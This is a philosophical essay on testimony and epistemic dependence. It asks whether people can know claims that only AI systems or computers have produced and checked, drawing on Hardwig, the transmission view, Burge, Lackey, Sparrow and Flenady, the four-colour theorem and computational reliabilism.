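# Trust in machine-verified knowledge: can a chain of deference to AI end in no one who has checked the claim?

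## Knowledge on another's word, and the problem of the unchecked claim

Most of what anyone knows came from someone else. People know their own date of birth and the distance to the moon because they heard it from a parent or read it in a book, and very few ever look into the grounds. Philosophers call this source of belief testimony. In epistemology, the theory of knowledge, they ask when a hearer who takes a speaker's word comes to know what the speaker said. Speakers lie, make mistakes and put things badly, so the hearer needs some reason to take their word. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemological Problems of Testimony* calls this difficulty the Vulnerability Problem.

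Philosophers have usually assumed that when people accept a claim on another's word, someone further back has checked it. Artificial intelligence has made that assumption less safe. AI systems now write mathematical proofs that other programs check, so a claim can reach readers before any human has examined the grounds for it. Whether those readers can know that the claim is true is disputed.

A patient takes a tablet for high blood pressure because her doctor told her that it lowers the risk of a stroke. The doctor never tested the drug. He follows a guideline, which a panel of specialists wrote after reading the report of a trial. The trial's investigators assigned patients at random to the drug or a dummy pill and counted the strokes in each group. *Deference* is believing a claim because a source says so, without having examined the grounds for it oneself. The patient defers to the doctor,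 the doctor to the panel, and the panel to the investigators. A series like this, in which each party believes the claim on the word of the next, is a *chain of deference*. The investigators are the *end of the chain* because they defer to no one else for the claim. They made a *direct check*, which means that they examined the grounds for the claim (here the trial data, elsewhere a proof or an experiment) rather than the record of whoever reports it.

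Real chains are more complicated than this. The panel did examine the design of the trial and the published numbers, but it took the investigators' word that the numbers were honest. The investigators included nurses who took the readings, a statistician who ran the analysis, and doctors who decided what counted as a stroke. Perhaps none of them could vouch for all of the work.

If the patient wants to be more careful, she can look up the doctor's qualifications or ask a second doctor. This checks the source of the claim but not the trial data. With a good deal of training, she could also obtain the data and go through them, which would check the claim itself. Understanding why the drug works is different from either check. Investigators can establish that a drug prevents strokes without knowing how, and a pharmacologist can explain how it ought to work without having seen whether it does.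 Similarly, someone reading a mathematical proof may confirm every step and still not see why the theorem is true.

### Hardwig's argument

The American philosopher John Hardwig put this kind of dependence at the centre of the theory of knowledge. His paper *Epistemic Dependence* (1985) begins with a list of things he believes without having the evidence, including that smoking causes lung cancer and that his car keeps stalling because of the carburettor. He could imagine collecting the evidence for any one of these beliefs, but life is too short to do so for all of them.

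Suppose A has evidence for a claim *p* and B has none, but B knows that A carried out the necessary inquiry. B then has good reasons to believe that A has good reasons to believe *p*. Hardwig holds that this gives B good reasons to believe *p* too, though he points out that these reasons are odd because they are not evidence for *p*. The case for *p* gets no stronger when B finds out about A. If a rival expert C has evidence against *p*, only A's evidence counts against C's, and B's confidence in A adds nothing. An appeal to authority therefore cannot establish anything by itself. For a chain of appeals to be sound, Hardwig writes, "it must end with someone who possesses the necessary evidence".

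B may be unable to carry out the inquiry, regardless of training, and unable to judge or even understand A's evidence. Hardwig uses himself as an example. He never mastered first-year calculus, so he may never have the evidence for relativity theory himself. He still thinks his belief in the theory is rational. Otherwise, people would become less rational as their culture learned more, since each of them could examine a smaller share of its knowledge.

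Hardwig concludes from this that it is sometimes irrational to think for oneself, and he expects many philosophers to dislike that conclusion. A patient who doubts her doctor can ask other doctors about him, but this only lengthens the chain, because she then relies on one doctor's word about another. Hardwig allows that a layperson may reasonably refuse to defer to an expert who has a stake in the answer, is lying, or is covering for colleagues. When the best experts disagree, she should suspend judgement or admit that her grounds for picking a side are not rational.

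The argument so far concerns rational belief, but knowledge requires more. On the standard analysis, a person knows *p* if she believes it, has good reasons for it, and *p* is true. One might insist that the reasons be her own. Hardwig replies with the example of a 1983 physics paper with 99 authors, which reported how often a beam of high-energy light produced particles containing charm quarks. William Bugg, one of the 99, told him that building and improving the equipment took about 50 person-years. Around 50 physicists then spent perhaps another 50 person-years collecting data. Five regional groups divided up the analysis. They looked through more than two million photographs, measured 300,000 events and ran the results through computers to isolate 47 events of the right kind. One group, which handled about a third of the data, spent some 60 person-years on its share. If the rest of the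 analysis went at the same rate, the whole project took about 280 person-years, which is the total that *Contextual Trust* (2023) takes from Hardwig's later paper.

No one could have done this alone, and many of the 99 would not know how the team had arrived at a given number in their own article. They were all experimentalists, so none could have revised the theory as the result might require, and few theorists could have run the experiment.

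Hardwig reduces such cases to a small network. The letters *m*, *n*, *o* and *p* stand for claims:

- A knows that *m*.
- B knows that *n*.
- C knows that A knows that *m*, and knows that if *m*, then *o*.
- D knows that B knows that *n*, that C knows that *o*, and that if *n* and *o*, then *p*.
- E knows that D knows that *p*.

Suppose there is no other way to find out that *p*, and that nobody has examined the grounds of more than one piece. Does anyone know *p*? A philosopher who says no must also deny that most cooperative science produces knowledge. Hardwig finds that unacceptable, so he leaves his readers a choice. Either D and E know *p* "vicariously", without having the evidence and perhaps without fully understanding what they know, or no individual knows *p* and only the community of A to E does. In 1985 he does not decide between these, but he remarks that the communal answer may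 be easier to accept, since it keeps the old idea that a knower must have the evidence, though it gives up the idea that the knower is a person.

Hardwig's second paper, *The Role of Trust in Knowledge* (1991), takes the other horn of the dilemma, that individuals can know vicariously. Miller and Freiman also read the two papers this way in *Trust and Distributed Epistemic Labour*, attributing to the 1985 paper the view that the community is the knower. The later argument rests on what Hardwig calls the principle of testimony: A is justified in believing *p* if she has good reasons to think that B is justified in believing it. (Hardwig has swapped the letters, so A is now the one who defers.) In a stronger version, if A knows that B knows *p*, A knows it too.

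Kappel (2014), in *Believing on Trust*, shows that the stronger version needs hardly any defence. Nobody can know what is false, so "B knows that *p*" implies *p*. If A knows that B knows that *p*, and knows this implication, A can infer *p* and so know it. Kappel sees the real problem in the premise that A knows that B knows *p*. Members of a large collaboration mostly do not know that their colleagues did their parts properly. They only have no sign that their colleagues did not. The principle then does not apply, and their trust needs some other basis.

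Hardwig proposes trust, which he admits is partly blind. A has to trust that B is truthful, competent in the field, careful in this piece of work, and aware of the limits of her own knowledge. These are traits of character as much as of intellect, and A can seldom verify them. Hardwig also does not think self-interest will keep researchers honest, because institutions often fail to detect or punish fraud.

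Mathematicians cite published theorems without always checking the proofs, as Geist, Löwe and Van Kerkhove (2010) observe, and that is knowledge by testimony like any other. An experiment may cost millions to repeat, but a proof is on the page, so in principle mathematicians could work through every proof they use, and some think they should. In *Dialogue Types, Argumentation Schemes, and Mathematical Practice* (2020), an anonymous mathematician describes a "schism" between colleagues who would never use a result without having understood its entire proof and colleagues who would. Checking is hard. Greiffenhagen notes that nobody can sight-read a proof, and that finding a mistake in one can be even harder than understanding it.

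Hardwig's mathematical case is the Bieberbach conjecture. It concerns functions of a complex variable that are smooth and one-to-one on the disc of radius 1, written as a series

f(z) = z + a₂z² + a₃z³ + …

and it puts a limit on every coefficient: |aₙ| ≤ n. Ludwig Bieberbach proved the case n = 2 in 1916, and over the following decades others managed the third to the sixth coefficients. In 1984 Louis de Branges of Purdue University proved it for all of them, which Zorn, in *The Bieberbach Conjecture*, calls the biggest mathematical news of the year.

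Few of de Branges's colleagues believed him at first, because he had announced other results that turned out to be wrong, according to ThatsMaths' *De Branges's Proof of the Bieberbach Conjecture* (2021). They changed their minds after he visited the Steklov Institute in Leningrad, where a team of mathematicians went through the argument, filled a few gaps and accepted it. The proof depends on deep properties of certain special functions, and Purdue University's *Purdue Professor Solves 68-Year-Old Math Problem* credits Walter Gautschi, a computer scientist there, with helping to test the conjecture numerically. Most mathematicians who have since used the theorem have relied on the word of a handful of readers.

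The episode separates the two kinds of check unusually clearly. De Branges's record was a fair reason to doubt him, but his proof was correct, and only reading it could settle the matter. When he announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a still more famous problem, two decades later, mathematicians again judged the claim by its source. *The Strange Case of Louis de Branges*, in the London Review of Books, recounts that reporters' mathematical contacts told them they could safely ignore it, although none of those contacts claimed to have read the paper.

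Andersen, Andersen and Sørensen (2020), in *The role of testimony in mathematics*, report that before using a result without checking its proof themselves, many mathematicians want several experts to say they have checked it. Andersen et al. think this is sensible because people with different backgrounds go through a proof in different ways, so each additional reader makes a surviving error less likely.

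Jonathan Adler, Elizabeth Fricker and Alvin Goldman think Hardwig makes B's position out to be worse than it is. They reply that B's trust is not blind, because a hearer usually has plenty of indirect evidence, such as confirmation from other people, the speaker's reputation, and the experts' record of successful predictions. Miller, in *Why (Some) Knowledge Is the Property of a Community*, accepts that such evidence exists but doubts that there is enough of it. Justification comes in degrees, and B may have enough to believe something reasonably but not enough to know it. That seems right as far as it goes, so showing that B has some evidence is not enough to resolve Hardwig's dilemma.

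More recently, Machery (2025) has objected in *Science Without Trust* that science can run on reliance alone, without trust. He takes trusting a colleague to mean proceeding on the assumption that she has good reasons for what she reports, and relying on her to mean assuming only that she is able to have good reasons and is trying to. A baseball manager relies on his best hitters in this sense, knowing that they will miss more often than they hit. Perhaps science can run this way, but someone who merely relies on a report believes only that it might be true, which falls short of knowledge. This does not trouble Machery, who thinks that knowledge in the philosopher's sense is rare in science anyway.

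### The unchecked claim

Machines already had a part in Hardwig's examples. Computers helped to pick out the 47 charm events, and de Branges had numerical tests to encourage him. But physicists decided what the computers should look for, and mathematicians in Leningrad read the proof. Each branch of the network, followed back far enough, came to a person who had examined that piece of the grounds. Take those people away and there is an argument that no one knows the result:

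1. A person knows a claim by deference only if someone in the chain has checked it.
2. There are claims that only machines have produced and verified.
3. What a machine does is not checking in the required sense.
4. So no one knows those claims.

The conclusion follows if the premises are true. By premise 2, no human has checked the claims directly, so anyone who knew them could know them only by deference, which premises 1 and 3 together rule out.

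Premise 1 is close to Hardwig's remark about where a chain of deference must end. But in the 99-author paper, no single person had checked the whole claim. If the premise requires one person to check everything, much of modern physics does not count as knowledge. On a looser reading, it requires only that some person has examined each part of the grounds. The physicists could meet that requirement, but a proof that no human has read could not.

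Whether premise 2 is true is a question of fact, and the answer for any given claim may change as soon as a person checks it. Most candidates for unchecked claims come from mathematics, such as the proof about the Navier–Stokes equations of fluid flow that OpenAI announced in September 2026.

Premise 3 depends on what counts as checking. Lean, a program that tests every step of a proof written in a formal language, looks like a checker if checking means going through the grounds for a claim and rejecting it when they fail to support it. But if checking requires appreciating that the grounds are good, Lean looks more like an elaborate measuring instrument, and someone still has to vouch for it. In *Accepted proofs* (2023), the number theorist Andrew Granville raises the same worry when he asks whether an automated prover's claims "can be provably verified".

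The main views disagree about these premises. Defenders of the transmission view, on which testimony can pass knowledge on but not create it, accept premise 1, so for them, whether a claim that satisfies premise 2 is known depends on premise 3. Reliabilists, who count a belief as justified when the process that produced it yields mostly true beliefs, deny premise 1. Those who hold that a community can know what none of its members has checked amend premise 1 to allow the checking to be spread across many people. Those who tie knowledge to human understanding accept premise 3 and make premise 1 stricter by requiring that a person grasp why the claim is true. Those who think a proof checker can end the chain deny premise 3 for proof checkers. Others deny premise 3 more broadly and would let one AI system check another, provided that the two do not tend to make errors on the same claims.

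## The view that someone in the chain must have checked

On the transmission view, a speaker can let a hearer know that the bakery is closed only if the speaker knows it too. Graham and Bachman (2019), in *Counterexamples to Testimonial Transmission*, compare this to a bar tab, which a friend can pay for you only if the friend has money. The philosopher Robert Audi, whom they quote, writes that testimony "transmits knowledge but does not, as such, generate it".

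Defenders of this view disagree about who in the chain must know the claim. Audi and Michael Welbourne hold that a hearer can know *p* on a speaker's word only if that speaker knows *p*, so every speaker in a chain must know it. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Epistemological Problems of Testimony*, Michael Dummett, Paul Faulkner and others accept a weaker principle, which requires only that the first speaker know *p* from something other than testimony. Premise 1, that a person knows a claim by deference only if someone in the chain has checked it, is close to this weaker principle.

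The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists a comparison with memory among the main motives for the view. Someone who correctly guesses the date of a battle and remembers the guess for twenty years still does not know the date. Tyler Burge emphasised this comparison in "Content Preservation" (1993). *Is Memory Preservation?* summarises his position as the claim that memory and testimony both pass on what someone has already verified, either the same person earlier or another person.

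Burge's comparison of testimony to memory suits mathematics. A mathematician near the end of a long proof may rely on a lemma she proved an hour ago. She needs her memory to recall the lemma, but her reason for believing it is still the proof, not the reliability of her memory. Burge thinks something similar happens when a colleague tells her the lemma. She needs to hear the words, but her hearing isn't what justifies her belief. Philosophers call knowledge *a priori* when it rests on reasoning alone, and Burge's thesis, as the philosopher Peter Graham states it, is that a speaker's a priori knowledge can give the hearer a priori knowledge too. On this view, people who have never seen a proof can still believe the theorem because of the proof, but only if someone in the chain of testimony has followed it.

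The idea of inheritance is probably too literal. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes an example of Leonard's in which one detective has excellent evidence that Steph alone robbed a restaurant, and another has excellent evidence that Seth alone did. Each tells you only that there was exactly one thief. You seem justified in believing them, but if you had inherited their evidence, you would have evidence against two people. Still, both detectives investigated the theft, so the example does not count against premise 1.

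Rumours make a better argument for the premise than memory does. Suppose everyone in a town says that the mayor is about to resign, but they all heard it from neighbours and nobody has spoken to her or her office. Even if she does resign, nobody in the town knew that she would. Anyone who traces the story back will go round in a circle or reach someone who made it up, and it makes no difference how many people repeat it. *LLM-generated text is not testimony* (TsviBT, 2025), an essay on the forum LessWrong, gives a small example. David thinks Alice should be ostracised because Carol says she is a liar and Bob says she is a cheat, but Carol and Bob both rely on Eve. If Eve invented the story, David has no evidence against Alice.

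The problem with the rumour is that it has no connection with the mayor's plans, but it does not follow that a person has to supply one. If an automatic rain gauge sends its reading to a website and everyone in town repeats the figure, they are not spreading a rumour, even though nobody has looked at the gauge. A defender of premise 1 can answer that an engineer once tested the gauge. But the engineer checked the source of the claim, not this morning's rainfall, so the defender needs another reason to insist that a person must have checked the claim itself.

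### Teachers who do not believe what they teach

Jennifer Lackey's best-known case against the transmission view concerns Stella, a schoolteacher and devout creationist. Her school requires her to teach evolution and keep her own opinions out of it. She prepares good notes from reliable books and tells her pupils that *Homo sapiens* evolved from *Homo erectus*. They believe her and now seem to know it. Knowledge requires belief, and Stella does not believe what she taught, so the pupils have learned something from a speaker who did not know it.

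Defenders of the view can easily reply that the biologists who wrote Stella's books knew about human evolution, and that Stella passed their knowledge on to the children without having it herself. This reply drops the principle that every speaker in the chain must know the claim, but keeps the principle that the first speaker must.

Graham designed another case to block the reply. Mr Jones, also a creationist, teaches second grade and has acquired a sophisticated understanding of the fossil record in order to teach it. On a field trip he finds a fossil, works out that it comes from an extinct creature, and tells the children that the creature lived on that spot millions of years ago. He does not believe this, since he does not think the earth is that old. No book mentions the fossil, so no biologist further back in the chain knew about it, and if the children know that the creature lived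 there, they are the first people who do. Adam Carter and Philip Nickel worried that the case might not work because a schoolteacher was not enough of a scientist, so they imagined researchers with world-class training who publish a discovery that their religion forbids them to believe.

Some defenders reply that the children are not relying on Mr Jones. They treat his words as a sign, as a farmer might treat the behaviour of his cows as a sign of rain without supposing that the cows know about it. Graham and Lackey answer that if a teacher who believed in evolution had said the same words, the children would have relied on her testimony in the ordinary way, and their state of mind is the same when the speaker is Mr Jones.

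Other defenders loosen the principle and suggest that the speaker may only need to be in a position to know. Mr Jones is in that position because he has all the evidence and lacks only the belief. Stephen Wright says something similar about justification. Mr Jones has a justification for the claim and bases what he says on it, so he passes the justification on without having used it to form a belief himself. Burge later replied that knowledge was spread along the chain, since other people knew what such fossils show and Mr Jones could interpret this one because of what they knew.

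Premise 1 needs none of these repairs, because it requires only that someone checked the claim, not that they believed the result. Mr Jones checked directly when he found the fossil, examined it and drew the right conclusion. In Lackey's case, a neurosurgeon falsely tells Millicent that her vision is unreliable. She ignores him, and when she sees a badger, she tells her friend Bradley. Lackey thinks that Bradley knows there was a badger and that Millicent does not, since she had good reason to doubt her eyes. Millicent still checked the claim, because she saw the badger herself.

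The cases that threaten premise 1 are stranger. Lackey imagines a woman, Bertha, whose head injury makes her lie about the animals she sees. A surgeon cannot repair the damage, so he adds a second lesion that makes her misidentify animals in a way that cancels out the lies. Nearly every time she sees a deer, she takes it for a horse, then lies and says it was a deer. Lackey holds that when Bertha tells Henry there is a deer nearby, he knows it, because her reports are reliable. Yet Bertha misidentified the animal, and nobody else in the chain saw it.

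In a case of Charlie Pelling's, a suspicious farmer hears a rustle in the bushes and, with no other evidence, shouts, "Randy, you're trespassing on my land". Randy is there, and had not known whose land it was. The farmer was guessing, but Randy would hardly have heard the shout if he had been anywhere else. Graham and Bachman note that the loosened principles do not easily cover this case, and that the Bertha case is a challenge for them too. A defender can always deny that Henry and Randy know anything, and it is hard to call that denial unreasonable because few people have firm opinions about such odd situations.

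### Whether anyone further back knew

An AI system that repeats what it found in a textbook is in much the same position as Stella. It may have no beliefs about evolution, but the biologists did, and they had checked them. TsviBT complains that large language models produce summaries without sources, so readers cannot find out who first made a claim. This is a serious practical problem, but it doesn't count against the transmission view, which requires that somebody knew, not that the reader can find them.

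The reply is harder to use when the system produces something new. Baggio's *Counter-closure principles in the age of complex software systems* gives the example of AlphaFold, a Google DeepMind program that predicts the three-dimensional structure of proteins. Biologists knew the physics of folding but could not do the calculations, and their experimental methods for determining structures were slow and expensive. Baggio concludes that AlphaFold originated its predictions rather than merely relaying them.

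Burge's idea of knowledge spread along the chain cannot be enough by itself, though it looks promising here because scientists knew a great deal that supports the predictions. Every theorem follows from axioms that mathematicians already accept. If people in the chain only had to know things that support the claim, any theorem would qualify as soon as a machine printed it, whether or not anyone had read a proof, and premise 1 would rule out nothing. Defenders of the premise therefore have to say that someone must also have connected the pieces of supporting knowledge. Mr Jones did so with his fossil, but only the machine has done so when no one has read the proof.

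The suggestion that a speaker need only be in a position to know faces a similar difficulty. Mr Jones refuses to believe something, but he is in a position to know it because the evidence makes it reasonable for him to believe it. If a program has no beliefs, it is unclear what it would mean for a belief to be reasonable for the program. A defender could still count the program as a possible knower, but then the program could also be the one who checked, and the defender would have to give up premise 3, that what a machine does is not checking.

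### Counter-closure

Under closure principles in epistemology, someone who knows *p* and competently infers *q* from it also knows *q*. Counter-closure principles go from the conclusion back to its source. Baggio states the version for inference roughly this way: if someone knows *q*, and believes it solely because she competently inferred it from *p*, then she knows *p*. The version for testimony is Audi and Welbourne's strict principle that for a hearer to know something from a speaker's testimony, the speaker must know it too. A third version replaces knowledge with understanding. All three rest on the idea that a conclusion can be no better grounded than its source.

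A case of Ted Warfield's counts against the principle for inference. A man with a meeting at 7 p.m. looks at his expensive watch, reads 2:58, and concludes that he is not late. The time is actually 2:57. His premise is false, so he does not know it, but he surely knows that he is not late. Baggio contrasts him with someone who sees a classmate, Nogot, driving a Ford and infers that somebody in the class owns one. Nogot does not own the car, but another classmate, Havit, happens to own a Ford, so the conclusion is true but is not knowledge. Baggio explains the difference by what each person could fall back on after discovering the mistake. The man with the watch could fall back on the belief that it is about 2:58, which is true and supports the same conclusion, while the person who saw Nogot has no such belief.

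The watch case also raises a problem for a reply to the fossil case. Elizabeth Fricker and Faulkner have argued that the children falsely assume Mr Jones knows what he is telling them, and that this assumption prevents them from knowing it themselves. But if a person can know something by relying on a falsehood, as the man with the watch does, a false assumption does not always prevent knowledge. The watch case has less bearing on premise 1, because the man did look at a watch, and it was only a minute off.

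Baggio's example for testimony is an invented AI system called HealthBot-X. Tom has had muscle weakness, pain and episodes of paralysis for more than five years, and no specialist can explain why. His partner enters his symptoms, scans and history into the system, which suggests a rare neurological disorder, stiff-person syndrome, and recommends an antibody test. The doctors form their beliefs about Tom's condition from this output, confirm the diagnosis and treat him successfully. Baggio argues that the case has the same structure as Stella's classroom and as Federica Malfatti's example of Lilith, a teacher who explains climate science accurately but privately denies it. Anyone who accepts that pupils can learn from such teachers should accept that doctors can learn from HealthBot-X.

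The antibody test is a problem for the example. A doctor who orders a test to confirm a diagnosis is treating the diagnosis as a hypothesis, and once the result comes back, a person has checked it. Baggio expects this objection and replies that the doctors gain a basic understanding from the AI alone and a fuller one after the test. But a defender of the transmission view would dispute that the doctors have anything more than a good hypothesis before the test.

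Baggio also targets the strict principle, and he explicitly sets aside the weaker one that only the first link must know. Lilith's pupils are at the far end of a chain that begins with climate scientists, so a defender of the weaker principle can accept everything he says about her. The relevant example is AlphaFold, where the chain begins with the program. A biologist asked why she believes an untested prediction would probably point to how well the program has done on proteins whose structure was already known. This is evidence about the source, and whether it can give her knowledge is a question about reliability that we cannot answer from counter-closure alone.

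### Someone to answer for the claim

Sparrow and Flenady (2025), in *The Testimony Gap*, have a different reason for wanting a human in the chain. They start from Robert Brandom's account of assertion. Someone who claims that an object is made of copper also commits herself to the claims that it conducts electricity and is not aluminium, and she owes reasons to anyone who challenges her. In Brandom's view, a two-year-old who announces that the house is on fire has not really made a claim, because he does not understand that he ought to run.

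Only someone others can hold responsible can make commitments like these. Most philosophers who have considered the matter deny that anyone can hold a machine morally responsible. Sparrow and Flenady deny it because a machine has no face or body in which people could recognise remorse, but their argument works with any other reason for the same conclusion. If a machine cannot be responsible for a claim, it cannot assert one, and so it cannot testify. Its output is then worthless as evidence unless a human being vouches for it. Sparrow and Flenady call this problem the testimony gap.

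Sparrow and Flenady compare an AI system to Brandom's parrot, which a trainer has taught to squawk "That is red" in front of red things, perhaps very reliably. Brandom allows that a listener can infer from the squawk that something red is nearby, as she could from a photocell. But she is then reading an instrument, and she is responsible if she gets it wrong. Sparrow and Flenady think people overlook the gap because a designer, manufacturer or regulator has usually vouched for a machine before anyone else uses it. They also worry that people may unfairly have to answer for outputs they had no means of verifying. Even when someone vouches for the machine, they think the gap can be "only plastered over", because a community can always decide later that it should not have accepted that person's word.

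Sparrow and Flenady do not require the voucher to check the claim, so their argument does not support premise 1, though it appears to. They think it may be enough that a person with a record of sound judgement has observed the machine over time and found it reliable. Such a person has checked the source of the claim. A regulator could vouch for a diagnostic program without having examined Tom, and a mathematician could vouch for a proof checker without having read the proof it accepted. The responsibility argument requires the chain to end in someone who will answer for the claim, but that person may never have looked at the grounds for it.

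TsviBT makes a more practical version of the demand. People stake some of their reputation on what they assert, and over time listeners learn whom to believe about which subjects. They can also ask the speaker what she meant, how she knows and what she is still unsure about. TsviBT argues that text from a language model has nobody behind it who could take part in that exchange.

One reply is that a hearer can learn from speech that is not testimony. In *AI-Testimony, Conversational AIs, and Our Anthropocentric Theory of Testimony*, Freiman (2024) reports that Fricker calls recorded announcements at railway stations "fake testimony", but adds that a passenger who finds out that a machine is speaking does not lose her basis for believing the announcement. Sparrow and Flenady could respond that the railway company stands behind it. Freiman thinks the usual concept of testimony is too centred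 on humans, because it requires a speaker who has intentions, whom others can hold to standards, and whom they can trust in the full sense. He proposes a separate concept, "AI-testimony", for statements that a system produces without direct human involvement and that strike listeners as human speech. This concept does not settle when anyone should believe such statements.

Baggio would keep the requirement that a testifier meet certain standards and drop the requirement of responsibility. Nobody blames a heart for failing, but a doctor can still ask whether it pumped blood, did so normally and does so reliably. One can judge a diagnostic program in the same way. Sparrow and Flenady need not disagree, because one can judge the parrot that way too. They would say that a source can meet such standards without being obliged to give anyone a reason.

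An example from Lackey, described in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, suggests that a hearer may not need to be owed a reason in order to know what she is told. Your friend tells you that the ice cream shop is open, and Evelyn overhears. Your friend has given only you her assurance, but Evelyn is as good a judge of what she hears as you are, and she seems to have just as good a reason to believe it. Lackey uses this against the view that a hearer's justification comes from an assurance made to her personally. It is less of a problem for Brandom's view, since the friend is answerable for what she said whoever hears it. But it still raises the question of what being answerable contributes. Presumably it makes speakers more careful and lets others correct them, which both help make what they say true. If that is all it contributes, a machine that is accurate for other reasons could do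 without it.

In a master's thesis, *The Turk Is Mechanical, and Yet He Plays*, Bell (2026) proposes that philosophers model AI systems as human testifiers without deciding whether the systems actually testify, and carry over conclusions from the human case where the analogy is good. Following Mary Hesse's work on analogies in science, Bell requires that the two share observable features, that these features explain the conclusion in the human case, and that no known difference prevents the conclusion from carrying over. For instance, a layperson choosing between two experts looks at their track records and possible biases, and she can do the same with two AI systems. Bell's main illustration is Amber Ross's adaptation of Hardwig's conditions for deferring to an expert whose reasoning one cannot follow. Ross argues that if people may defer to such experts even on morally sensitive questions,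 an AI system's opacity (its users' inability to follow how it reaches its decisions) does not by itself rule out deferring to it.

Bell answers the charge of anthropomorphism by saying that treating a system as if it were a testifier does not attribute a mind to it. He also accepts that the method is of little direct use where the answer depends on how a system works internally. That restriction is sensible, but it means he cannot use the method to show that Sparrow and Flenady are wrong about what assertion requires. Their requirements are close to sincerity, a stake in the consequences, and being someone whom others can resent, all of which Bell lists as differences between humans and AI systems.

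It also cannot show that premise 1 is satisfied. Bell compares a human expert's possession of evidence with an algorithm's access to relevant information. The comparison is fair for some purposes, but Hardwig's expert has examined her evidence, and anyone who accepts premise 3 will deny that a program with access to the same information has examined it.

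## The view that a reliable source is enough

Reliabilists require only that the process behind a belief yield mostly true beliefs, so premise 1, that someone in the chain must have checked the claim, looks too strong to them. People can know how warm it is by looking at a thermometer, though it has no beliefs, has examined no evidence and cannot justify its readings. If that counts as knowledge, a person can learn something from a source that has checked nothing.

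Anyone who doubts a thermometer can compare it with another one or put a hand out of the window. Since 1976, mathematicians have had to decide what to think about a result whose supporting argument no human can check unaided.

### The four-colour theorem

Francis Guthrie conjectured in 1852 that four colours are enough to colour any flat map so that no two countries with a common border have the same colour. Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken proved it in 1976. They supposed that some maps need five colours and considered the smallest of these. They showed that it would have to contain at least one arrangement of countries from a long list, and that any map needing five colours and containing one of these arrangements could be turned into a smaller map that also needs five. This contradicts the assumption that the original map was the smallest, so no map needs five colours.

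The list had more than a thousand entries, and *Proofs Versus Experiments* says that nobody could in practice construct it without a computer. Appel and Haken themselves write that nobody can check the proof without one either.

Some mathematicians disliked the proof because it seemed to have no structure. The philosopher Thomas Tymoczko had a different worry. In "The Four-Color Problem and Its Philosophical Significance" (1979), he argued that a traditional proof is surveyable, meaning that a mathematician can confirm every step. Appel and Haken's argument instead relies on two claims about a machine. The first is that if a computer of a certain design, running a certain program, gives a positive result for every arrangement on the list, then the list has the property they need. The second is that a computer ran the program and gave those results. This second claim is a report of an experiment,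 and Tymoczko concluded that the proof has a gap which the experiment fills. In a passage quoted in the slides *Computers, mathematical proof, and the nature of the human mind*, he says that mathematicians can know the theorem "only a posteriori", meaning partly from experience.

Tymoczko compared the computer to Simon, an imaginary genius on Mars. The Martians find Simon so impressive that they accept his results even when they cannot follow him, and they write "Simon says" in place of a proof. Tymoczko thought an appeal to a computer has the same form, except that people have good evidence that computers work. He therefore thought mathematicians do know the theorem, in the way that physicists know the results they get from instruments. This view already amounts to rejecting premise 1.

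Tyler Burge replies in "Computer Proof, Apriori Knowledge, and Other Minds" (1998) that someone who accepts a theorem from a computer can know it a priori, by reason alone. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Tyler Burge (1946—)* presents his work on computer-aided proof as an extension of his account of testimony. That work draws on his distinction between justification and entitlement, which Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews' *Cognition through Understanding* describes as groundwork for most of his arguments. A person has a justification when she can cite good reasons for a belief, and an entitlement when she may rely on a source without being able to cite any. Burge thinks people are entitled to rely on memory, perception and other people's words, which he calls resources for reason. He would treat a mathematician's eyesight when she reads a printout like her memory of a lemma, as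 something she needs but not as her reason for believing the mathematics.

This explains how a physical process could carry a priori knowledge from one place to another, but the knowledge has to start somewhere. The mathematician or a colleague once followed the proof of the lemma she recalls, but nobody had followed the computer's work on the thousand-odd arrangements. Burge could say that the computer followed that part of the proof, which denies premise 3, that what a machine does is not checking. Or he could say that relying on a good resource is enough even when nobody followed the proof, which denies premise 1. Either way, he and Tymoczko agree that mathematicians know the theorem but disagree about what sort of knowledge they have.

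Some people believe the theorem for more ordinary reasons. The computer scientist Richard Lipton, in *the four color theorem* (2009), says that he tends to believe Appel and Haken but has no first-hand knowledge of the proof. He knows Appel's son, who helped with the programming, and he likes Haken's habit of giving earlier mathematicians four-fifths of the credit. "Someone like that deserves to be right", he writes. He also mentions that a number of details in the proof were wrong and had to be fixed. It is hard to see what Haken's modesty shows about whether a program is correct.

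John McCarthy, another computer scientist, thought the remedy was to use the computer more. His *Letter to Mathematical Intelligencer* (1986) proposes proving a program correct, checking that proof with a proof-checking program, and running the program once. Proof assistants have since made this practical, but whether one can end the chain of deference is a separate question.

### Opacity and the grounds for reliability

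Computers have spread the problem well beyond mathematics. The philosopher Paul Humphreys calls a process epistemically opaque to a person at a given time if she does not know every element of it that bears on whether to believe the result. He calls it essentially opaque to her if, given the kind of creature she is, she could not know them all. The usual reason is speed. *In defense of reliabilist epistemology of algorithms* (Durán, 2025) quotes Humphreys's observation that a human could in principle examine each step of a computation if it were slowed down enough. But nobody has the time, and a simulation slow enough to follow would be useless.

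Durán and Formanek (2018), in *Grounds for trust*, break the definition into two demands. The person must have access to every step and be able to survey the steps, which means checking them in a finite time. Whether a process is opaque therefore depends on who is examining it. An engineer who knows a processor's circuits could justify every step of a tiny program that prints "hello world", but hardly anyone could do the same for a climate model. Julian Newman objects that opacity is mostly a symptom of bad software engineering, and that well-built programs are clear. Durán and Formanek reply that good engineering also produces opacity, because programmers deliberately hide the details of one level of a system from people who work at another.

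If a person had to survey a process before believing its result, she could believe very little that comes out of a computer. Durán and Formanek avoid this by adapting Alvin Goldman's process reliabilism. Goldman's rule is that if *S* believes *p* as the result of a reliable process, *S* is justified in believing *p*. The process must tend to produce truths, so one lucky success is not enough. Goldman compares it to an espresso machine. A bad machine may produce one good cup by luck, but only a good machine makes the next cup likely to be good as well. In *computational reliabilism*, the process is a computer simulation, or more recently any algorithm, and researchers have four kinds of grounds for calling it reliable:

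- Verification and validation. Researchers verify a simulation by testing whether it solves its equations correctly. They validate it by comparing its results with measurements of the real system.
- Robustness analysis. They build several different models and look for results that all of them produce. Ajelli and colleagues compared two simulations of an influenza epidemic in Italy, one that represented individual people and another that divided the population into regions. The two agreed closely on when the epidemic would peak. The regional model infected 5 to 10% more of the population, and the researchers could say which of its assumptions caused this.
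- A history of successful and unsuccessful implementations. Programmers keep techniques that have worked and drop those that have not.
- Expert knowledge. Specialists choose the assumptions and recognise when a result falls outside the range they expect.

Durán and Formanek consider expert knowledge rather weak by itself and think verification and validation are stronger. They note that climate scientists often have to rely on expertise anyway, because they have so little data to validate against.

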